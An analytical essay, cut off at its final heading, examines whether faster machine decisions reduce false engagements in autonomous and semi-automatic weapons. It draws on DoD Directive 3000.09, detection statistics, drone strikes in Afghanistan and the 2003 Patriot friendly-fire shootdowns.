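# Does Machine Reaction Speed Reduce Errors in Lethal Targeting?

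## What does the case for machine speed claim, and what counts as an error?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person switches it on, can select and attack targets without further action by that person. This is essentially the definition in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on such weapons, usually called Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon's only change to the 2012 definition was to drop the word "human" before "operator".

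Since at least the 1980s, before the present debate about artificial intelligence, warships and air-defence batteries have had guns and missiles that can fire by themselves at incoming missiles and aircraft. Two episodes dominate discussion of what can go wrong. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship had a highly automated combat system, but its crew made the decision to fire. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. More recently, armies have begun to use software that recommends targets on the ground.

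One argument for autonomous weapons is that machines react faster than people, so they should make fewer mistakes about whom or what to fire on. Whether that follows depends on what happens in the seconds before a weapon fires and on what counts as a mistake.

### One engagement, step by step

A warship whose radar stands 20 metres above the water cannot detect an object flying five metres above the waves until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. When the object appears, the crew does not yet know whether it is a missile. If it is a missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it will hit the ship about 90 seconds later. At 850 metres a second, the crew has just over 30 seconds, and the ship's own interceptor needs part of that time to fly out.

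The engagement begins with detection, when the radar picks up an echo. The echo may come from an aircraft, a flock of birds or the sea surface. An operator can adjust the radar at this point but has nothing to decide. Reaction time is the interval from a sensor's first detection of an object to the decision to fire or hold.

Over the next few echoes, the ship's computer builds a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed and height. The computer may merge two aircraft into one track or split one aircraft into two, and an operator can correct this by comparing the picture with a neighbouring ship's. The computer then classifies the object by comparing its speed, height and heading with stored profiles of different kinds of object. The operator can overrule the classification if he or she notices something odd in time.

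The ship also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An answer with the right code is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is not, since a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder or the wrong code, or the ship's own equipment may be faulty. With enough time, the crew can repeat the query, call the aircraft by voice or look up civil flight plans, but they drop these checks first when they have only seconds to decide.

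A person or machine then decides whether to fire, based on the evidence and on the firing threshold, which is how much evidence of hostility the rules require. Commanders usually set the threshold hours or days earlier. Under the NATO order "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not recognised as friendly; under "weapons tight", it may fire only at what it has recognised as hostile. The same crew with the same radar may therefore fire at a silent track one day and not the next. After launch, a crew can sometimes destroy its own missile in flight. Otherwise it can only assess the result and choose whether to fire again. Officers call the whole sequence the kill chain: find, fix, track, identify, decide, fire, assess.

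A person can therefore act at nearly every step, but has much more influence at some steps than at others. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argue that talk of a human "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous oversight in the moment, which even many conventional weapons lack, and that the important judgement comes before anyone deploys the weapon. That fits air defence quite well, but it also exposes a weakness in the arrangement. A commander who sets the threshold in the morning is judging a class of future tracks and knows nothing about the particular aircraft that will appear in the afternoon.

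### Who selects the target

Air-defence weapons differ in how many of these steps they leave to people, and a single weapon may offer several settings.

| Setting | Who selects the target | Who orders the shot | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator, from the sensor picture | The operator | Nothing happens until he or she acts |
| Semi-automatic | The operator, from tracks that the machine has classified and ranked | The operator | Withhold approval |
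| Automatic, with a supervisor | The machine, by preset criteria | The machine | Veto the shot in the time available |
| Automatic, with no supervisor | The machine, by preset criteria | The machine | Switch the weapon off, if anyone notices |

Automatic mode is a setting in which the weapon fires by itself on tracks that meet the criteria unless a person stops it. Supervised autonomy is an arrangement in which a person watches the weapon select and engage targets and can veto an engagement. If an accident account mentions only automatic mode, readers can't tell whether anyone was watching, or how closely.

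The Pentagon uses roughly parallel terms. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and operator-supervised autonomous if it selects targets itself but lets an operator step in before unacceptable damage occurs. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches these levels to the popular phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", and notes that people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

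Semi-autonomous weapons cause much of the difficulty. Under the Directive, such a weapon may acquire, track, identify and prioritize potential targets and time the shot, provided that an operator keeps control over which targets it engages. A machine can thus do all the classification and leave the operator only to approve or reject each target. If the classification is wrong, the error has entered the kill chain before the human decision, and the weapon still counts as under human control. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, extends the point to command software, arguing that a program that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones is selecting and engaging targets in the Directive's sense, whatever the drones themselves can do.

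*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates decision-support programs, which only advise people, from autonomy inside weapons, and warns that criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. Praise does not always transfer either. A gun's success at stopping missiles in their last seconds of flight is weak evidence that a program will rank buildings well for an air staff with hours to spare.

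### Two kinds of error, and the denominator

A false engagement is firing on a friendly, civilian or otherwise unlawful target. Friendly fire is a false engagement against one's own or allied forces. A missed engagement is a failure to fire in time on a real threat. Both errors can kill, and steps that reduce one often increase the other. For example, a battery that fires more readily will tend to miss fewer threats but commit more false engagements. Anyone who claims that a machine makes fewer errors therefore has to specify which kind decreased and how the other changed.

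The official US term, "unintended engagement", is narrower than "false engagement" in one respect. The Directive defines it as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Read literally, this excludes cases where a crew hits the aircraft it aimed at but has misidentified it, as the Vincennes crew did. "False engagement" works better for comparing people and machines, because under the Directive's term a machine's misidentification would count and a person's might not. The Directive also addresses the tension with missed engagements, stating that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

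An error count has to be divided by exposure, the number of occasions on which an error could have happened. Suppose that in the same month battery A tracks 10,000 friendly and civilian aircraft and ten enemy missiles, while battery B, in a quiet sector, tracks 100 such aircraft and ten missiles. Both shoot down all ten missiles, but A also shoots down two of the aircraft and B shoots down one. B has fewer false engagements, and a smaller share of its shots are errors, one in eleven against one in six. But B shoots down one in every 100 harmless aircraft it tracks and A one in every 5,000, so B is fifty times as likely to shoot down any given harmless aircraft.

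The gap comes from the base rate, since a far smaller share of the objects observed in A's sky were hostile. Exposure also depends on the weapon's setting. A battery whose crew has locked its launchers may track thousands of airliners without any chance of shooting one down, so those airliners do not belong in the denominator. Published accounts of shootdowns rarely include the number of harmless tracks the weapon could have fired on but did not.

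Legislation now before the US Congress might help a little with measuring error rates. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would require weapons to keep records of target-selection data and logic. The repository would improve the count of errors. Only the records could supply the number of opportunities for error, and only if they include the tracks on which a weapon held fire.

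### The argument from speed

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some attacks leave less time between detection and impact than people need to recognise the threat and act.
2. Where people do have time to act, haste, fear and fatigue cause many of their errors.
3. Machines decide sooner than people, and they tell hostile objects from harmless ones at least as well.
4. Therefore autonomous engagement produces fewer errors than engagement by people.

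The warship's half-minute makes the first premise easy to accept for fast missiles at short range. But it supports a conclusion only about missed engagements, because a crew that cannot fire in time loses the ship and a machine might save it. For false engagements, the argument depends on the other two premises, especially the second half of the third, that computers discriminate as well as a crew. Computers are quick, but one that reads a corrupted track will reach the wrong answer sooner. Whether a computer discriminates as well as a crew is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the machine, the airspace and the data it works from.

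The case for machine speed also depends on which human the machine is compared with. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a night and day in the Afghan mountains in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Exhaustion and stress were present, as the second premise would lead one to expect. But all his information indicated an approaching enemy, so a faster decision based on it would have produced the same shots. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. This is an argument for better evidence, and he wants a person to keep making the decision.

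Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude, open ocean or structured airspace, where he thinks objects are easy to tell apart. This assessment is generous, given that the Patriot shootdowns happened in the air.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known scholarly advocate of the wider claim, has argued since the 2000s that robots could behave better in battle than soldiers do. Among his reasons are that a machine can combine information from more sources than a person can, and faster, before it uses lethal force, and that a robot can hold its fire because it has no life of its own to protect. A 2018 US government paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons made a similar argument, listing automated target identification and less need for immediate fire in self-defence among the technology's humanitarian benefits. In both cases,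 part of the machine's value is that it allows more time before firing, which is very different from firing first.

Hitoshi Nasu and Colonel Christopher Korpela, both of the US Military Academy at West Point, make a related case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, written before the 2023 revision of the Directive. They expect autonomy to reduce human error because on-board sensors and data shared within a swarm can verify a target, and because the weapon can break off an attack when it detects civilians or a mismatch. They treat speed mostly as background, arguing that these safeguards will matter more as wars get faster. They give no error rates, and their examples describe what such weapons "could" do.

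Other arguments about autonomous weapons do not depend on any finding about speed. People who object on grounds of dignity, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), reject a machine's choice of a human target even when the choice is correct. People worried about accountability ask who is responsible for a wrong choice. A commander may also want autonomous weapons to keep soldiers out of danger, without believing that the weapons pick targets better.

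### The exemption in US policy

US Directive 3000.09 ordinarily requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Paragraph 1.2.d exempts several groups of weapons from that review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive too quickly or in too great a number for a crew to handle one by one. These weapons must be defending an occupied installation or a craft with people aboard, and they may select only materiel targets (equipment). A separate clause covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. Exempt weapons must still meet the Directive's general testing requirements.

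An earlier Department of Defense version already allowed supervised weapons to defend against such attacks, but excluded "selecting humans as targets". Neither that wording nor the current one gives a friendly pilot much protection. On an ordinary reading, an aircraft is equipment whether or not someone is in it, so a supervised battery may select a crewed aircraft and remain within the exemption.

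The exemption depends only on the first premise, that some attacks are too fast for people to counter. The Directive does not commit the Pentagon to the view that machines identify targets better than crews do. It lists human error as a possible cause of failure, along with software coding errors, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

This text is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the Directive and required a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a quick rewrite could endanger US and allied forces if it cut short testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators. One of the six questions his office made public was how the new Directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing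 on American troops.

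## When does a faster decision become a more accurate one?

When a machine shortens reaction time, the defender gains extra seconds. Whether those seconds prevent false engagements depends on how the defender uses them and whether watching the track longer would provide useful evidence.

### A time budget

Suppose a ship detects a missile 24 kilometres away. The missile flies at 300 metres a second, the ship has to destroy it at least 6 kilometres out, and the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second. The missile takes 60 seconds to cover the 18 kilometres to that point, and the interceptor takes about 7 seconds to get there from the ship. The ship must therefore launch no later than about 53 seconds after detection. As a formula, with D for the detection distance, R for the distance at which the interceptor must meet the missile, v for the missile's speed and u for the interceptor's:

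latest launch = (D − R)/v − R/u

If a crew needs 40 seconds to classify the track, query it, report it and get permission to fire, and a computer needs 5 seconds for the equivalent steps, the crew has 13 seconds to spare and the computer has 48. These figures are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any ship, and a faster missile sharply reduces the spare time.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
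|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the 6 km point after | 60 s | 21 s |
| Latest launch | 53 s | 15 s |
| Slack for a 40-second crew | 13 s | None: 25 s too late |
| Slack for a 5-second computer | 48 s | 10 s |

Against the slower missile, the computer is 35 seconds faster than the crew. The ship can use that time to keep tracking the contact and run the identity checks that a hurried crew skips, and still launch in time.

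A ship's computer can fire earlier than its crew, which leaves time for another shot if the first misses. If the computer launches 5 seconds after detection, the interceptor meets the missile nearly 17 kilometres out, against 9 kilometres for the crew. Allowing 5 seconds to assess each result, the computer gets three shots in succession and the crew gets one. If each shot had an independent 70% chance of success, the ship would stop 97% of such missiles instead of 70%. But if the computer has mistaken an airliner for a missile, the extra shots make it more likely that the airliner is hit.

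The ship can use the time it gains to engage more targets. A crew that handles one missile at a time can deal with one in the 53 seconds, while the computer can deal with ten. That may save the ship in a mass attack. But if the chance of error on each track stays the same, the expected number of errors is ten times higher for ten decisions than for one. The same would apply when software lets an air force strike more targets.

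Finally, the enemy can cancel this gain by using faster missiles. Against the 850-metre-a-second missile, the computer has less time to spare than the crew had against the slower one. The ship now needs automation to survive, but nobody has gained any time to check what the object is.

The time a faster weapon saves can be used to watch a target for longer, fire earlier or engage more targets, but only watching for longer can reduce misidentification. A commander who sets the weapon to launch at the first opportunity therefore gives up the extra accuracy that its speed might have allowed.

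### Sensitivity and the firing threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s, separates two things that people often confuse when they call a weapon accurate. One is sensitivity, or how well a sensor or judge can tell hostile from harmless, regardless of its readiness to fire. The other is the firing threshold, which commanders set in advance.

Suppose a computer gives every track a threat score. The scores of harmless tracks form a bell curve centered on zero, and those of hostile tracks form one centered on a higher number, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two peaks, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity. If d′ is 5.4, a threshold of 3.1 catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the commander lowers the threshold to 2.3, those figures become 99.9% and 1%. Missed engagements fall tenfold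 and false alarms rise tenfold, but the computer is no better or worse at telling the two kinds of track apart. Changing from "weapons tight" to "weapons free" has the same kind of effect.

Speed alone doesn't improve a sensor's ability to tell hostile tracks from harmless ones (its sensitivity, or d′), but it can allow more looks at each track. If the looks are independent and equally good, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so four looks double it. For example, a sensor with a d′ of 2.7 on a single look, and a threshold set to catch 99% of hostile tracks, would wrongly flag about 35% of harmless tracks after one look and about 0.1% after four independent looks. This is the best theoretical argument that machine speed can improve accuracy, but it fails if the looks aren't independent.

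### How many looks are enough

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when an observer should stop gathering evidence and decide. His method, the sequential probability ratio test, let inspectors of war supplies accept or reject a batch as soon as the evidence was strong enough, instead of testing a fixed number of items. The method applies equally well to a radar track.

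After each look, the observer calculates a likelihood ratio: the probability of everything seen so far if the track is hostile, divided by its probability if the track is harmless. The ratio starts at 1. Let α be the chance of firing on a harmless track that the commander will accept, and β the chance of letting a hostile one go. Wald's rule is then roughly as follows:

- fire if the ratio rises above (1 − β)/α;
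- dismiss the track if the ratio falls below β/(1 − α);
- otherwise, look again.

With α at 0.001 and β at 0.01, the ship fires at a ratio of 990 and dismisses the track at about 0.01. If every independent look doubles the ratio, it reaches 1,024 on the tenth look and the ship fires. If every look halves it, the ship dismisses the track after seven. In practice, some looks raise the ratio and others lower it, so a decision usually takes more looks. Wald and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average.

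Under the rule, the 35 seconds could make the decision more accurate. If the radar looks at the missile every four seconds, starting at detection, the tenth look comes at 36 seconds. A computer that needs 5 seconds to act on that look can launch at 41 seconds, within the 53-second limit. A crew that needed a full 40 seconds after its last look could use only the four looks from the first 13 seconds, which bring the ratio to 16. Real crews take in some evidence while they work, so the true gap would be smaller. Even so, the faster decision is the more accurate one in this example, because the ship can base it on ten looks instead of four.

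Speed gives no advantage if a harmless aircraft would produce the same echo as a hostile one. Each look then multiplies the ratio by 1, so the ratio never reaches 990 however fast the machine is.

Repeated checks are more dangerous when they only seem independent. Suppose hostile aircraft never answer an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and 2% of friendly ones also fail to answer. The first silence multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 50. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not answer a second query either, so a second silence should not raise the odds further. A computer programmed to treat the queries as independent would multiply the odds by 50 again, for a total factor of 2,500, and fire. Sending the queries faster would make it commit this error sooner. A voice call or a check of civil flight plans would help more, because neither depends on the transponder.

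Wald's test also has no deadline, but the ship has only 53 seconds. If the ratio stands at 200 when time runs out, the commander must either fire on less evidence than they wanted or risk the ship being hit. In practice, the standing orders decide which error the commander risks.

### The base rate

Suppose a defender observes 10,000 friendly tracks and 20 hostile ones over some period, and its computer achieves the error rates in the example above. It flags 99% of the hostile tracks, which is about 20, and 0.1% of the friendly ones, which is 10. It therefore labels about 30 tracks hostile, and about a third of those labels are wrong. A crew that reads "99% detection, 0.1% false alarms" on a specification sheet might expect far fewer wrong labels.

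The likelihood ratio gives the same result. Before any look, the odds that a given track is hostile are 20 to 10,000, or 1 to 500. Evidence with a ratio of 990 raises them to about 2 to 1. If the commander wanted no more than one wrong label in a hundred, the ratio would have to reach about 49,500, which takes sixteen doublings instead of ten. At one look every four seconds, the sixteenth look would come 60 seconds after detection. That is too late for the ship to intercept the missile, so even a computer that decided instantly could not meet that standard with this radar.

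Speed changes these numbers only if it allows more observations of the tracks. A computer that sorted all 10,020 tracks in a minute instead of a day would still mislabel the same ten. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also hard for a developer to prove, because it requires testing on thousands of harmless tracks.

The base rate of real threats varies a great deal with the setting. An object skimming the waves towards a warship at 300 metres a second is very unlikely to be an airliner, so the rate is much higher for a weapon that fires only at such objects than for a battery that watches a whole region's air traffic. Patriot crews in 2003, for instance, faced many thousands of coalition flights and only a handful of Iraqi ballistic missiles. How much speed helps therefore depends partly on how narrowly the commander has defined what the weapon may fire at.

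### Hours of watching: Kabul and Uruzgan

Extra time does not always improve identification. Some of the best-known misidentifications on the ground came after hours of observation.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired on a car whose driver the operators believed was a suicide bomber from the Islamic State's Afghan branch. The driver, Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The military had watched him from the air for eight hours, according to The Intercept (2021). CBS News reported that the strike killed seven children and three men. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led an investigation that interviewed 29 people and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The Air Force kept the full report classified,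 so the public has had to rely on a short summary and Said's press conference.

In terms of Wald's test, confirmation bias means treating an ambiguous observation as if it doubled the likelihood ratio. An observer who already thinks the driver is a bomber can do this for eight hours and become steadily more certain without learning anything.

Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a US research organisation that studies military operations, identify a related flaw in the procedure in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Lewis analysed civilian casualties for the US military in Afghanistan. They note that the car reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's premises that day. The US military counts visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a person, but it had no matching process for finding visits that would suggest he was harmless. With this procedure, watching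 for longer can raise the ratio but can hardly lower it.

Said thought that time mattered. He told reporters that he had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had to decide in hours with the same data, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. He also knew what he was looking for, which the team did not. He called the strike "very unique" and warned against drawing wider conclusions from it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* doubts that the case was so exceptional and uses his own account to question the methods behind the whole drone programme.

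One detail does support faster machines. The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed in real time. Lewis and Ilachinski propose software that would flag people entering the target area and perhaps pause the engagement automatically. The software would have to be fast in order to delay the shot. It might have saved the children, but it would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber.

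A similar mistake led to an attack on a convoy in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010. *Improving Lethal Action* (Lewis 2014) reconstructs the attack from the military's own investigation. A Predator drone crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours, believing they carried fighters about to attack a US Special Forces team. Imagery analysts at another base reported children among the passengers, whom they also described as adolescents, but the drone crew spoke of "teenagers" and later of "military aged males". The crew also told the ground team that the analysts had seen two weapons in a vehicle, though the analysts had not reported this. The ground team, which could not read the analysts' messages, called for an air strike, and helicopters fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties.

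So the ground team had hours of observation, but all of it came from a single, distorted source. The vehicles were about 12 kilometres from US forces by then, and the investigators found no urgent need to attack them. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women typically wear. A few seconds of new evidence, seen from a different place, let the pilots correct an error that had persisted through the whole morning's surveillance.

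Armed drones provide a wider test, because they can stay over a target far longer than most crewed aircraft. In 2014 a task force at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cited this persistence when it argued that criticism of drones for causing excessive civilian casualties had little basis in fact. Lewis disagreed, because military data from Afghanistan showed that a drone engagement was ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as one by a crewed aircraft. He explained in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* that the incidents harming civilians caused about the same number of casualties with either kind of aircraft.

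Lewis attributes the difference to gaps in the training of drone crews and analysts, a communications chain in which someone often had information that would have stopped the strike, and poor awareness of the area around the target. CNA (2018) adds that the figure is specific to its period and setting. Drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different kinds of missions, which would make the ratio a poor measure of the drones themselves. But the ratio shows that long observation did not guarantee a low error rate.

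### Tactical patience

The best evidence that waiting helps also comes from Afghanistan. In 2009, commanders there began calling for "tactical patience", which meant taking more time, when the situation allowed, to confirm what a target was before attacking.

Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half of civilian casualty cases, troops had attacked civilians they mistook for the enemy. Commanders had assumed that most of the casualties were bystanders to attacks on real enemies. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report that Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, went further and called misidentification the primary cause. Precise weapons don't prevent these errors, because the mistake is in the choice of target.

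Two of Lewis and Ilachinski's examples show how patience can prevent errors. In one, a soldier at a checkpoint fired a warning flare at a car, but it kept coming. The weather was hazy, and he judged that he had time to fire a second flare before shooting at the car. The driver saw it and stopped. In the other, the crew of an attack helicopter saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved the helicopter to look from another angle and saw that the two were children.

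In both cases the wait produced a new kind of evidence. The second flare gave the driver another chance to behave differently from an attacker, and the helicopter's new position gave its crew a view without the faults of the old one. Hovering in the same place for another ten minutes might not have helped.

A warning works only if harmless people respond to it differently from attackers. Some US troops used green lasers to warn drivers, and the drivers took green to mean "go". The troops then fired on people who kept driving, although a confused civilian was as likely as an attacker to do so. In Wald's test, the likelihood ratio for that observation was close to 1, but the soldiers treated it as much higher.

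Removing a useful warning can also lead to deaths. After warning shots harmed civilians in a few cases, forces in Afghanistan stopped firing them. Lewis and Ilachinski say civilian harm rose overall because troops had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

Better equipment can serve the same purpose as a change of position. In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people moving rocks on a ridge, near a place the enemy had attacked from before. The enemy had attacked the post every day for a week, and one of the people seemed to have a weapon on his back. The soldiers attacked, and later learned that they had killed one girl and wounded four others. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles. For this problem, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis recommends long-range optics, warning devices and longer study of normal civilian life in an area.

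Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year of the changes and kept falling, and that the rate of harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that civilian deaths caused by the NATO-led force had fallen 69% by 2012. The available figures do not show that waiting got more soldiers killed, although a patient crew can commit a missed engagement. The troop fatality rate in ground fighting was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, and Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent harm to missions or increase in friendly casualties.

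These results are only weak evidence for patience. Commanders also restricted air strikes, changed checkpoint procedures and retrained their troops, and the published totals do not separate the effects of each change. The military's first broad study of the subject, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), describes its data as ranging "from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent". Analysts also mostly examined incidents in which civilians were harmed, so they had fewer records of times when troops waited and either spared a civilian or lost a real target.

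The troops in these cases already had time they weren't using, so they did not need a machine to give them more. Lewis and Ilachinski found that soldiers in Iraq tended to fire on apparent threats at distances far greater than self-defence required. In the missile example, by contrast, a crew uses most of its time just reaching a decision.

Watching a target for longer can make identification worse. Lewis and Ilachinski describe cases in which a drone crew correctly identified a fighter and followed him, then lost him among other people or vehicles and followed a civilian instead without noticing. Each extra hour adds another chance for this mistake, unless someone keeps checking that the target is still the same person.

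## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq had about a minute at most to review a computer's identification of each target, while troops in the Afghan cases often had hours to look again.

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where one soldier decides whether to engage and another fires. Several batteries answer to a battalion command post. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode.

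Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly, and the Army at first told units not to use the mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles left crews too little time to run an engagement by hand. In 1992, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, advised caution about the change.

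The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 believed they were shooting at missiles. The batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of advisers that reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon. Iraq flew no aircraft during the war, and Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all.

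The public record has large gaps. The Pentagon published only a summary of the Defense Science Board's report, and the Army classified the reports of its own board of inquiry, although Hawley read and quoted from them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Army also circulated a lessons-learned briefing, which did not explicitly give the causes.

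### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the RAF board of inquiry's findings on what happened next.

1. The crew of a Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar tracked the second Tornado.
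2. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight profile now met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer.
4. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. The interceptor hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

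The criteria in step 2 were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying a target as a missile. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's transponder before take-off, but the RAF board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, as well as the encrypted Mode 4, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The RAF board listed this as a contributory factor, though Mode 1 could have helped only if the faulty transponder could still reply in it.

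The crew also had little outside information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The RAF board considered them fully trained, but said their training was for generic threats and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

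Investigators at US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board, by contrast, listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and how the Army used it. McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), uses the case as an example of an accident caused by interactions between parts. That reading fits the RAF findings, in which the transponder is the only component that broke.

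### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

A day or two after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, a radar-homing missile, which destroyed the radar dish and hurt nobody. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) quotes a Washington Post report that the battery "apparently" prepared to fire. The Defense Science Board describes the incident only as an attack on a battery that US aircrew mistook for an enemy one.

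The National Interest's *Fact*, drawing on the air-war historian Benjamin Lambeth, reports that other pilots had already had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call radar planes to get Patriots to break their locks. In this case a person made the mistake. The F-16 pilot knew a radar was tracking him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired. Firing sooner would not have corrected his assumption.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, told The Register (*Patriot missile*) that the HARM was the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre. If so, the battery that killed the Tornado's crew was guarding against a weapon that only its own side had. But the RAF board referred to a known threat from Iraq, so Postol may have overstated this.

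### The Hornet

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The order was meant to give people a chance to check the target again before firing.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. One battery identified a Hornet as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command post ordered the launch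 of two interceptors, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command did not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile.

Hawley gives a different account of the order. The battalion's tactical director said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired.

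Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battery that fired but left before the shootdown. In *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), unnamed Army sources say the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. Pressing one tab would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

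According to the same sources, the display at another battery about 100 miles further south changed the second Hornet's symbol from unknown to ballistic missile. That battery also had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the Hornet survived.

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there was enough evidence after launch to destroy the interceptors in flight. Central Command took no disciplinary action. Hawley called the board's reasoning hindsight bias.

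### How often did it happen?

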